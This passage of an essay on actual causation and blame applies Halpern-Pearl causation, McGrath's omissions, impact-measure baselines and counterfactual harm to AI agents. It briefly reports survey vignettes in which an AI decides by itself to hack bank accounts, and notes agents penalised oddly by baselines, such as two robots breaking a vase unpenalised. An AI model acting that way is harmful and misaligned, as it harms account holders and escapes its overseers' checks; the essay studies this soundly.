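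The definition is still in use. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates it with the same bottle and the same frozen variable, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds that Suzy's throw and her hit are causes but Billy's throw is not. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) bases its synthetic tests on two patterns, preemption and overdetermination. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces Suzy with an autopilot, Billy with the human driver and the bottle with an injured pedestrian.

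### Smashing a vase that is about to fall

Suppose the conveyor belt will drop a vase at step 6, and an agent smashes it at step 5. The crude measure from the open-door example gives a penalty of 1 at every step where the vase is broken in the actual history but intact in the baseline. The agent gets a penalty of 1 at step 5 under the plain inaction baseline and nothing after that, because the vase is broken in both histories from step 6. If the agent had instead smashed a vase on a safe shelf at step 5 of a 20-step episode, the total penalty would have been 16.

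The stepwise baseline with averaged rollouts makes the gap even larger. With γ = 0.99, waiting one more step preserves a rollout value of 1 − γ, or 0.01, so smashing the doomed vase gives a penalty of 0.01, compared with 1 for the safe one. By Halpern's definition, the agent is just as much a cause of the breakage in both cases.

A measure of difference should give this result. Because of the agent, people had the vase for one step less, and that is the loss the agent should weigh when choosing what to do. Similarly, if frost will destroy an orchard's fruit tonight, an agent that picks the fruit this afternoon should not have to treat every apple as one that would otherwise have stayed on the tree. Halpern and Pearl make a similar judgment about a forest that would have burned in May if heavy rain in April had not kept it wet, and that burned in June instead. They say that the rain caused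 a fire in June as opposed to May, but did not cause there to be a fire. The inaction baseline treats the agent in the same way, as having changed only when the loss happened.

Using the same number to judge the agent afterwards would be a mistake. If a nurse kills a patient who had an hour to live, the difference is one hour of life, but an inquiry also has to establish who killed the patient. The small penalty also depends on a forecast. Someone might have been about to catch the vase, and an agent that wrongly expects things to break will underestimate the harm it does.

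The inaction baseline has a more serious fault when two agents do the damage. Suppose two robots strike the safe vase at the same step. Each robot's baseline includes the other's blow, because other agents' actions count as background dynamics. The vase is broken in both baselines, so neither robot gets a penalty. A designer who controls both robots can instead compare the actual history with one in which both do nothing, and penalize them together.

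*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses a related comparison to check claims about causes. It replaces the actual cause, and every later action that the cause preempted, with a no-op and checks whether the outcome still occurs. This seems a sensible way to test who broke the bottle, even if the backup is a branch, but it would be a harmful baseline for a penalty. If the designer also switched off the belt in the imagined history, the vase would stay intact there. The agent would then be penalized whenever the belt broke a vase, so it would again have a reason to interfere with the belt.

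### Voters, gates and storms

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility (2004) assigns numbers to cases that a yes-or-no definition treats alike. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. Each winning voter gets 1 in a 6–5 vote, 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, and 1/501 in a 1001–0 vote. An event that is not a cause gets 0.

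Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle depends on the model. If the model contains only the two throws and the breakage, Billy's throw has to change before Suzy's makes a difference, so her responsibility is 1/2. If the model also records which stone hit, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit. This requires no change to what actually happened, so her responsibility is 1. If we then rule out the strange history in which Billy's accurate throw misses, her responsibility returns to 1/2.

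The formula also applies when the voters are not people. Suppose a cellar floods if at least six of eleven sluice gates are open. A storm has forced ten of them open, and an agent opens the eleventh. The agent's gate would make a difference only if five of the storm's gates were shut, so the agent's responsibility is 1/6, the same as if ten colleagues had opened the others. If the storm had opened only five gates, the agent's responsibility would be 1.

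Responsibilities don't have to add up to 1, so the agent's 1/6 doesn't mean that the storm did five-sixths of the damage. Each of the eleven open gates has a responsibility of 1/6, for a total of 11/6, and in the case with six open gates the total is 6. The formula also counts changes regardless of how likely they are. The agent's responsibility is 1/6 whether storms open all ten gates regularly or once in a century.

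The agent's responsibility also depends on how the modeller describes the storm, even when the gates and the water are the same. If each of the storm's ten gates has its own variable, the agent's responsibility is 1/6. If a single variable gives the number of gates the storm opens, changing it from ten to five is enough for the agent's gate to make a difference, so the agent's responsibility is 1/2. If that variable can only be zero or ten, the agent's gate never makes a difference, and its responsibility is 0.

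Halpern describes a similar result for an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split the 1,000 votes evenly, the second has a responsibility of 1/2, because a single change by the first makes the second's vote decisive. By the same measure, someone who owns one share in a company could be half responsible for its decisions, which seems implausible. Counting changes works best when the voters are roughly equal and act separately, and a storm meets neither condition.

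### Who chooses the variables?

Critics often object that the modeller can get a different verdict by choosing different variables. In a model with only the two throws and the breakage, Suzy and Billy play identical roles, so no definition based on the equations can tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims are relative to a model and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". People who disagree about causes can then argue about which model describes the situation better. In their view, the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. Lawyers do much the same when they show that a bullet entered from the left and so came from one gun rather than the other.

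It may look as if SH and BH put the answer into the model by hand. Halpern and Pearl reply with a version that has no variable for whose stone hit. At each time i, let Tᵢ be 1 if someone throws a stone, Hᵢ be 1 if a stone hits the intact bottle, and Bᵢ be 1 if the bottle is broken:

Hᵢ = Tᵢ · (1 − Bᵢ₋₁)

Bᵢ = max(Bᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ)

Suzy's throw is T₁ and Billy's is T₂, and nobody throws at time 3. The first hit breaks the bottle, so H₂ = 0. If we remove Suzy's throw and hold H₂ at 0, the bottle is still whole at time 3, so her throw is a cause. A similar check shows that Billy's is not. This is a good reply because the same two equations apply at every step, and we can read the values from an ordinary record of when things hit and broke. An engineer could do the same with the vase on the belt.

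Adding variables to the model does not settle every case. In Halpern's forest fire, lightning and an arsonist's match strike together, and either would have been enough. In the plain model, each is part of a cause. If we add a variable for "a match fell and there was no lightning" and let the fire depend on lightning or on that variable, lightning becomes the only cause and the arsonist is not even part of one. The new equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy, although neither the lightning nor the match came first. Halpern defends the result by arguing that someone who builds the model this way cares only whether lightning was responsible. But someone who wanted to clear the arsonist could choose the same model, so accident investigators should choose the variables to represent the mechanism before seeing whom they clear.

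A related objection is that two models can have the same form but call for different verdicts. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. In one story, the lamp lights when at least two switches match, so A seems irrelevant. In another, it lights when at least one position has no switch. Position 0 is empty partly because A is at 1, so A seems to be a cause. With three switches and three positions, at least two switches match if and only if some position is empty, so both stories have the same equation. Halpern again answers by adding variables for the mechanism.

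The same difficulty arises when a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin decides not to add poison. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. People call the lightning a cause of the fire, but most deny that the antidote saved anybody. Under Halpern's definition, both the lightning and the antidote are parts of causes, and he suggests correcting this by considering which events are normal.

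### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Some theorists define causation in terms of sufficient conditions. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The test easily handles overdetermination. If two fires reach a house together, and either would have burned it down given its dry timber, the test counts both as causes because each is a necessary element of a sufficient set that excludes the other.

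Preemption is harder because Billy's throw also guarantees a broken bottle. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) therefore uses causal equations to define sufficiency in six ways and combines these with two definitions of necessity, giving twelve definitions of actual causation. Under one of them, Billy's throw wrongly counts as a cause because the definition requires only that the throw guarantee the outcome. Another is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, so the two approaches are more similar than they appear.

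The definition Beckers prefers requires every step between the cause and the outcome to have happened. The cause, together with other actual facts, must guarantee a series of actual events ending in the outcome, whatever values the variables outside the series take. There must also be an alternative to the cause that would not guarantee the outcome through that series or any part of it. Suzy's throw guarantees her hit, and her hit guarantees that the bottle breaks, whatever Billy's stone does. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause because it could break the bottle only through a hit that never happened.

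Beckers and Halpern disagree about Rosenberg and Glymour's example of an obedient gang. A leader orders his gang to join him in shooting a victim, and they all fire at once. Any one of the shots would have killed the victim. Nobody would have fired without the leader's decision, so he is a but-for cause. But if one follower had held back, the leader would still have killed the victim, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that, so on Halpern's definition only the leader is a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable, and it is a poor result for anyone who wants to base responsibility on causation. On Beckers's definition, each follower's shot is also a cause.

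Beckers also argues that his definition gives more consistent verdicts than Halpern's. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, and then the second man and a third man both shoot a prisoner. Either shot alone would have killed him. If the second man decided to fire on his own, Halpern's definition counts loading his gun as part of a cause of the death. If he fired because the third man did, Halpern's definition doesn't count it, even though the same shots hit the prisoner. Beckers's definition counts loading the gun as a cause in both cases.

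*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticizes rejecting a definition for one wrong verdict, since people disagree about many of the standard examples. In one of these, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, but both tracks are clear and later rejoin, so the train would have arrived anyway. With one variable for the train's track, the switch is not a cause of the arrival under Halpern's definition. It becomes a cause if each track has its own variable, because we can then hold the left-track variable at 0, so that without the switch the train is on neither track and never arrives.

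## A plant that nobody watered: blame for letting things happen

Suzy, the arsonist and the obedient gang all did something, but damage can also follow when nobody does anything. A woman pays a gardener to water her plant while she is on holiday, but he stays at home and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if he had watered it, so his failure to water it passes the but-for test for a cause. But the plant would also have lived if her neighbour, whom nobody had asked, or a stranger in Australia had watered it.

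Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, Wᵢ be 1 if person i waters the plant, and D be 1 if it dies:

D = H · (1 − W₁) · (1 − W₂) · … · (1 − Wₙ)

Every Wᵢ is 0, and changing any one of them to 1 saves the plant, so everyone in the world is a but-for cause of its death. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility doesn't distinguish between them either. The plant's survival already depends on each person without any other change, so each of the eight billion people gets a degree of 1.

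The inaction baseline gives the opposite result. Nobody acted, so the actual history matches the history of inaction, and nobody gets a penalty, not even the gardener.

This matters wherever things get worse on their own. Batteries run down and untreated patients get sicker, so for an agent in charge of them, doing nothing (the no-op) is a decision with a predictable result. A good theory should assign blame for the plant's death to the gardener but not to the neighbour. A harder case is a caretaker who, unasked and unpaid, has watered a plant in a stairwell every week for ten years and one week stops.

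### Letting nature take its course

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined action by what would otherwise have happened. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), he argues that nobody can open a door that a spring is already pulling open, or keep a door open unless it would otherwise close. From this he derives four elementary acts, each paired with a forbearance.

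| What happens if nobody acts | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| The plant is alive but will die | Keep it alive | Let it die |
| The plant is alive and will stay alive | Kill it | Let it live |
| The pot is empty and will stay empty | Grow something | Leave it empty |
| The pot is empty but a weed will come up | Keep the weed out | Let it grow |

A person forbears to do something only if he can do it but doesn't. The stranger in Australia can't reach the plant in time, so he doesn't forbear to water it, and neither does most of the world. The gardener and the neighbour both do. Von Wright also describes stronger senses of forbearing, in which the person knows he could act, or decides not to. If the neighbour saw the drooping leaves and walked on, he let the plant die in these senses too. The gardener's promise plays no part in the definition. The caretaker's ten years don't either, because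 without water the plant would have died "of itself" in any of them.

Von Wright does not count other people as part of nature. If two people shoot a third at the same time and either shot would have killed him, von Wright holds that each of them killed him. Under an inaction baseline, neither would be held responsible, as with the two robots that struck the same vase.

Later logicians built a related condition into logics of "seeing to it that". In a standard version, an agent sees to it that something happens if its choice guarantees the outcome whatever everyone else does, and the outcome was not already settled. The second condition rules out credit for events such as the sunrise, which would happen anyway. Oddly, though, the first condition means that the gardener doesn't see to it that the plant dies by staying at home, because the neighbour might still water it. No single person sees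 to it that the plant dies, but the people who could have watered it do so as a group. That seems a fair description of the physical facts, but it doesn't establish who owes the owner her money back.

### What somebody was supposed to do

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, poses a dilemma. Either omissions are never causes, or far more of them are causes than common sense allows. In her version of the plant case, Barry has promised to water Alice's plant, and Carlos, who lives in Australia, has never heard of it.

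Lewis accepted that Carlos's omission is a cause but suggested that we have no reason to mention it. McGrath replies that people sincerely deny that Carlos caused the death, rather than just leaving his omission unmentioned. Helen Beebee argued instead that omissions explain events without causing them, and that people confuse explaining with causing. McGrath objects that, on this account, Carlos's omission should explain the death just as well as Barry's does, so people should mistake it for a cause too.

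McGrath then looks for what distinguishes Barry from everyone else who didn't water the plant. Perhaps he is the person who would have watered it if anyone had. That fails for Larry, a liar who promises to water plants because he likes to see them die. A passer-by was far more likely to save the plant than Larry was, yet Larry's failure was a cause. Perhaps an omission is a cause only if it breaches a moral duty, but an alarm clock that doesn't ring can make someone late, and clocks have no duties. It doesn't work to ask whether the person could reasonably be expected to act either, because Larry could fake evidence that someone called Iris will water the plant, and Iris's failure to water it would then count as a cause.

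Her own proposal relies on what is normal, meaning what is supposed to happen. An omission causes an event if the omitted act would have prevented the event and it would have been normal for the act to do so. She adds a clause for knock-on effects, such as the death of a bug that lived on the plant. Standards of normality can come from a promise, a clock's design, a heart's function or a person's habits. One standard is enough, so Larry's promise makes him a cause even though lying is normal for him.

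So the gardener is a cause, but the neighbour is not. *Absence and Abnormality* makes the same contrast between a plant's owner and Jeff Bezos, since it would be very abnormal for Bezos to come and water the plant. McGrath describes a case much like the caretaker's. Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, but he forgets once and the plant dies. She counts his omission as a cause because his habit has set a standard.

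This gives the verdicts most people would probably expect, but because any one standard will do, someone who thinks that neighbours ought to look out for each other can count the neighbour as a cause too. McGrath concedes that her notion may look too mixed and vague for a theory of causation, and answers that causation by omission may be normative. Even if she is right, two auditors with different views of what neighbours owe each other will disagree about what killed the plant.

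### The undisturbed course of events

In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor* (2004), Maudlin tries to identify causes without first asking what would have happened otherwise. His model is Newton's first law. A body at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it, so we look for a cause only when it starts moving. If particle Q is the only thing to touch particle P, and P starts moving, then Q moved it. This is true even if the room is full of machines that would have fired another particle at P had Q missed.

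Maudlin thinks that people carry this habit into everyday life, dividing the world into systems that each follow a certain course when left alone, and treating whatever disturbs that course as a cause. This doesn't work in Conway's Game of Life, on which SafeLife runs, because a live cell has no natural tendency to stay alive or to die. The cause of its next state is the whole pattern around it.

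Whether people think someone prevented an outcome can depend on how they divide up the situation. In an example Maudlin takes from Michael McDermott, someone catches a cricket ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people at first deny that the catch kept the ball from hitting the window. If a second, infallible catcher replaces the wall, they say the first catcher did prevent it. Yet in both cases the window would have been safe without the first catch. Maudlin's explanation is that people treat the window and the wall as one system, a protected window, which the ball never threatened, but don't group a window with a catcher in the same way.

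The caretaker's plant works like the window example. If we define the system as a plant in a dry stairwell, its undisturbed course is to wither, and the caretaker disturbed that course every week until he stopped. His stopping then needs no more explanation than the fall of a stone that someone lets go. If we define the system as a plant with a caretaker, its undisturbed course is to stay green, and his stopping is the disturbance. Both descriptions give the same predictions about what would happen with and without watering. They differ on whether "doing nothing" means not watering or continuing to water as usual.

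Maudlin accepts that everyday causal judgments depend on such choices, but he allows us to criticize a description for being inaccurate or unreliable. By that standard, the plant and its caretaker form a good system, since it behaved predictably for ten years. A plant with a gardener hired yesterday has no record, and a plant with Larry has a terrible one. If we judged by reliability, we would blame the volunteer caretaker and excuse Larry, the liar, which can't be right if the aim is to decide who should answer for the plant.

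### Ranking histories by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, keep the structural equations and also rank possible histories from more to less normal. To show that the gardener's omission was a cause, we need a history in which he waters the plant and it lives. They call this history a witness, and it counts only if it is at least as normal as what happened. When several causes qualify, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause.

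They apply this to a neighbour who fails to water some flowers in hot weather, and show that each of four positions in the philosophical literature corresponds to a different ranking.

| Position | History in which the neighbour waters, compared with what happened | Is the omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Less normal | No |
| Omissions are always causes | At least as normal, and about as normal as one with cool weather | Yes, about as much as the heat |
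| Omissions are second-class causes | At least as normal, but less normal than one with cool weather | Yes, but less than the heat |
| It depends on what people are supposed to do | At least as normal only if the neighbour was supposed to water | Only if he was supposed to water |

Halpern's earlier *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) shows how such a ranking can single out one person among many who could have acted. Any of 100 doctors could have treated a patient, but only one was assigned to him, and nobody treated him. Each possible history gets a number for how exceptional it is: 1 if the assigned doctor treats the patient, 2 if nobody does, as happened, and 3 if an unassigned doctor does. Only alternatives no more exceptional than what happened count, so the assigned doctor's omission is a cause and the other 99 doctors' omissions are not. By the same reasoning, the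 gardener's failure to water the plant is a cause and the neighbour's is not.

Whether the caretaker's stopping counts as a cause depends on what "normal" means. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that the word can describe what usually happens or what ought to happen, and that people slide between the two. Schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if what most people did were a rule. Judged by habit, the history in which the plant is watered is more normal, so the caretaker's stopping is a cause. But if the building has a rule against watering plants on the stairs, that history is more normal by habit and less normal by the rule. The ranking may then leave the two histories incomparable, in which case the watered history is not "at least as normal" as the unwatered one, and his stopping is not a cause.

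The authors don't regard this flexibility as a fault. They hold that the equations are objective once someone has chosen the variables, but that picking out the cause of a particular event is tied to assigning responsibility. A lawyer who relies on a default has to argue for it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes the same view of the default it uses to measure harm. This seems to me the most honest position, but it leaves the disagreement about the caretaker explicit but unresolved.

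### How people divide the blame

Experiments show that norms affect what people call a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe one by Knobe and Fraser (2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, though both groups do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. Each participant saw only one of the statements.

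If either of them had left a pen there would have been no problem, so the but-for test can't explain the gap in ratings. Frequency can't easily explain it either, since both groups in the story take pens regularly. In a version where both groups were allowed to take pens, the ratings moved closer together. The assistant was rated more of a cause although nothing about the assistant had changed, which suggests that people compare candidates instead of judging each alone. Taking a pen is an act, not an omission, but *Cause by Omission and Norm* reports experimental evidence that norms also guide which of the people who failed to water a plant is seen as the cause.

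In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to divide causality between humans and AI systems. In every story, someone hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100, with roughly 50 to 85 people in each version.

| Version | Human's causality | AI's causality |
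|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | Over 90 | Under 30 |

In the first four versions, the average gap was 0.52 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of participants' individual gaps, a medium-sized effect. When both parties knowingly took part in the hacking, participants attributed more of the hacking to the human than to the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as less free than a human under orders.

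Another of their studies added a developer. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal for failing to test the AI as for ignoring the test results. The user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI.

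*Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation* (Stark, 2025) discusses legal theorist Andrew Simester's view that an omission can cause an outcome but can't relieve someone else of causal responsibility for it. On this view, if a vandal pours acid on the plant and the gardener fails to rinse it off, the vandal still caused the plant's death. Stark wants a fuller explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes at all.

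Carro and Lagnado's most worrying result came from describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. The two figures come from separate groups of participants and a single story. Still, people who write incident reports should be careful, because listing a system's components separately may halve the causality readers assign to its user.

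### Does a baseline carry a norm?

In the discussion under Krakovna's 2020 post on baselines, a commenter asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself. The default may be something that should happen or something that shouldn't, such as a car rolling towards a pedestrian. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is used to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. To specify what should happen, designers would need human input for each environment, which they try to avoid with impact measures.

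The commenter persisted, because killing someone by doing nothing feels different from merely not acting. Krakovna likened the inaction baseline to a world in which nobody deployed the agent. If someone dies in that world, the agent isn't responsible. She thought the word "killing" implied responsibility, and asked whether the question would still arise without that word.

Suppose a robot takes the caretaker's place. It has watered the plant every morning for three years and now either stops or carries on. If it stops and nobody else steps in, the plant is dead from day 3. The table shows on how many of the next ten days the plant's condition differs from the baseline.

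| Baseline | Robot stops | Robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Never deployed, and nobody else would have watered | 2 | 10 |
| Never deployed, and the owner would have watered | 8 | 0 |
| Idle from today | 0 | 8 |
| Carrying on as usual | 8 | 0 |

Krakovna's reply works for the first two rows. Whether the owner would have watered the plant is a question of fact, though a hard one after three years, and answering it doesn't require deciding whether plants ought to live. The reply doesn't work for the last two rows, because both predictions are correct and differ only in whether the robot is assumed to stop or carry on by default. Observing the plant further won't show which default to assume.

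She could answer that we should compare what happened with a world without the robot, but that comparison sometimes gives a bad answer. Suppose the robot has run a patient's ventilator for three years, and the patient would have died at the start without it. Compared with a world that never had the robot, switching off the ventilator today changes almost nothing, and keeping it on is a large deviation. A designer can fix this as Krakovna proposed for the rescued vase, by rewarding the robot for every day the patient lives. The norm is then part of the task reward, and the baseline remains a forecast. This is a sensible approach for duties that somebody thought to write down, such as the gardener's, which is in his contract. It doesn't cover the caretaker, who has no contract, though people may have come to rely on him without anyone deciding that they should.

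Another commenter suggested training a simple policy to represent what normally happens and using it as the baseline instead of the no-op. The caretaker robot's default would then be to keep watering the plant, so it would be penalized for letting the plant die. But if the robot had been slowly drowning the plant by overwatering it for three years, it would also be penalized for stopping.

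## Two treatments with the same survival rate

The caretaker's plant was certain to die without water, so people could disagree only about what counted as doing nothing. With a sick patient, everyone may agree that the right comparison is with no treatment, but usually nobody knows what would have happened to the patient without it.

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half the people who have it. A safe drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. On either drug, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues say doctors consistently prefer the safe drug, because everyone who dies on it would have died anyway.

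Patients in their model vary in three independent traits. Half are robust and would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to the safe drug, and 20% are allergic to the risky one. The allergy is as common among robust patients as among the rest, so half of the people it kills would have lived without the drug.

| Out of 100 patients | Safe drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Live with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
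| Live only because of the drug | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the drug | 0 | 10 |
| Die with or without the drug | 20 | 10 |

The risky drug also killed the ten people in its last row, in the way that Suzy's stone broke the bottle, but the disease would have killed them anyway.

### Counterfactual harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues define the harm and benefit of an action a, once its outcome y is known, by comparison with a default action ā. Leaving out the patient's background characteristics, the formulas are

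h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

b(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(a, y) − U(ā, y*))

Here U measures how good an outcome is for the patient, and Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced. Harm counts only the histories in which the patient would have been better off under the default, and benefit only those in which the patient would have been worse off.

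Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. If a patient dies on the risky drug, the harm is 0.5, because half of such patients would have lived without it. If a patient dies on the safe drug, the harm is 0. Before treatment, the expected harm of the risky drug is the 0.2 chance of death times 0.5, or 0.1, and the expected harm of the safe drug is 0. The expected benefit is 0.4 for the risky drug and 0.3 for the safe one.

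For any two utilities u and u*, max(0, u − u*) − max(0, u* − u) is simply u − u*. Averaging over all patients therefore gives

E[b | a] − E[h | a] = E[U | a] − E[U | ā]

The share of patients a drug saves minus the share it kills is 0.3 − 0 for the safe drug and 0.4 − 0.1 for the risky one. Both equal 0.8 − 0.5, the average effect that a trial would measure. An agent that maximizes average survival gives a death it causes the same weight as a life it saves, so it has no preference between the drugs.

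The same subtraction shows how much credit a drug deserves. If a hospital credits either drug with 80 recoveries per 100 patients, it is counting 50 people who would have recovered anyway, so the net credit is 30. But the risky drug saved 40 of its 80 survivors and the safe drug saved 30 of its 80, so a survivor who took the risky drug is more likely to have been saved by it, even though that drug does no more good overall.

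### What a trial leaves open

The 50% and 37.5% are probabilities of necessity, the same quantity calculated earlier for the driver in the traffic jam. Each is the chance that a patient who took the drug and lived would have died without it. Calculating it requires the four rows of the table above, but a trial measures only how many people survive with the drug and how many survive without it, since no patient can be in both arms.

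Let k be the share of patients who would die on the drug but live without it. The two survival rates then determine everything else:

| | Lives on the drug | Dies on the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live without it | 0.5 − k | k | 0.5 |
| Would die without it | 0.3 + k | 0.2 − k | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so k lies between 0 and 0.2. The safe drug has k = 0 and the risky drug has k = 0.1. A worse drug with k = 0.2 would kill only people who would otherwise have lived. All three would produce the same trial results, however many patients took part. If P₁ and P₀ are the survival rates with and without the drug, the general bounds, which Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive in a slightly different form, are

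max(0, P₀ − P₁) ≤ k ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁)

The probability of necessity for a survivor is (0.3 + k)/0.8, so it lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. For a patient who died on the drug, the chance that they would have lived without it is k/0.2, which ranges from 0 to 100%, so their family learns nothing from the trial about whether the drug killed them.

### What narrows the bounds

Knowing more about the patients can help. Suppose a blood test identified the robust ones. They all live without treatment, so if a robust patient dies on a drug, the drug caused the death. A trial that recorded the test results would show that no robust patients die on the safe drug and one in five die on the risky drug. Neither drug can worsen the outcome for the other patients, who all die without treatment. Since half of all patients are robust, k is exactly 0 for the safe drug and 0.1 for the risky one. These figures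 hold for the whole population, including people who never took the test.

A less suitable test may not help. If doctors could identify only the patients who are resistant to the safe drug, they would see a 50% death rate in this group both with the drug and without it. The drug might be doing nothing, or it might be killing one half and saving the other, so k could still be anything up to 0.2. Dawid and Senn show that the bounds shrink to a single number only if, in every group of patients, at least one of the two options leads to the same outcome for everyone, which is rare in medicine.

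Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that records of patients who chose their own treatment can also narrow the bounds. In one of their examples, 49% of men in a trial recovered on a drug and 21% recovered without it, so the drug could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 21% of men. Outside the trial, men who took the drug and recovered made up 49% of all men. These are all the recoveries on the drug that we would expect from the trial, so the men who declined it would never have recovered on it. But 21% of all men declined it and recovered, so the drug would have harmed exactly those men. Women had the same trial results, but their records imply that the drug would have harmed none of them.

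This reasoning requires the trial and the records to cover the same kind of people, which Dawid and Senn think very unlikely. They cite TARGET, an arthritis trial with two nearly identical parts run at different centres. Patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the start, and results differed between the parts even for patients taking the same drug.

Researchers can also add assumptions. Assuming that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived makes k equal to 0, but this assumes the answer. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider outcomes that remain partly random even when every hidden cause is fixed. They prove that allowing for this randomness does not by itself change the bounds, but it makes new assumptions possible, such as that no type of patient is certain to live or certain to die. If every type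 has between a 10% and a 90% chance of surviving, with or without the drug, then k in our example lies between 0.06 and 0.14. This interval excludes the safe drug because the original story includes robust patients who are certain to live, which the assumption rules out. If the drug were in fact safe, a doctor who relied on the assumption would wrongly conclude that it kills at least six people in a hundred.

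### Agents that penalize harm

To make an agent prefer the safe drug, Richens and colleagues subtract harm from utility:

V(a, y) = U(a, y) − λ · h(a, y)

The expected score is 0.8 for the safe drug and 0.8 − 0.1λ for the risky one, so any positive λ breaks the tie.

Penalizing risk instead of harm can make an agent overreact to background changes. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however heavy the penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, it cancels the investment, because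 the penalty covers the market's swings as well as the assistant's own effects. An assistant that penalizes harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the penalty's weight λ is above about 12, because the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does.

Richens and colleagues also calculated doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, from a model that other researchers had fitted to randomized trials. They measured harm against a dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no penalty for harm and 17.3 mg with a penalty of λ = 100. Choosing a dose with 0.2% less effect on symptoms halved the expected harm, and choosing one with 2% less effect reduced it by 90%.

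These percentages refer to a very small amount of harm. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm is about 0.005 points, while the best dose improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average. The calculation also assumes that some of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at any dose, which the trials could not confirm.

Richens and colleagues proved that no direct penalty on the risky drug, such as deducting extra points whenever someone dies on it, works in every environment. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. An action is strictly harmful if another action would give at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. For any factual objective, the environment can change so that maximizing the objective leads to a strictly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the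 change. The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two alternatives to the default and that no action's worst outcome is as good as another's best.

Suppose the hidden facts change so that the risky drug kills only people who would have died anyway, while everyone who dies on the safe drug would have lived without it. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the agent receives the same scores and still chooses the safe drug, even though it is now the harmful one.

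The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not that they are common. Agents that penalize harm would also choose the wrong drug after such a change unless someone corrected their causal model, because the outcome data are the same before and after it.

When nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the upper bound on harm instead. This keeps harm within the chosen limit, but the upper bound is 0.2 for both drugs, so the agent again has no preference between them. The penalty also counts every death from the disease as harm caused by the safe drug.

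An auditor may want to know how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that the auditor can infer this only approximately from the system's behaviour.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their account, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if the action, rather than some alternative, was an actual cause (by Halpern's definition) of their getting this outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if the alternative would not have led to a worse outcome.

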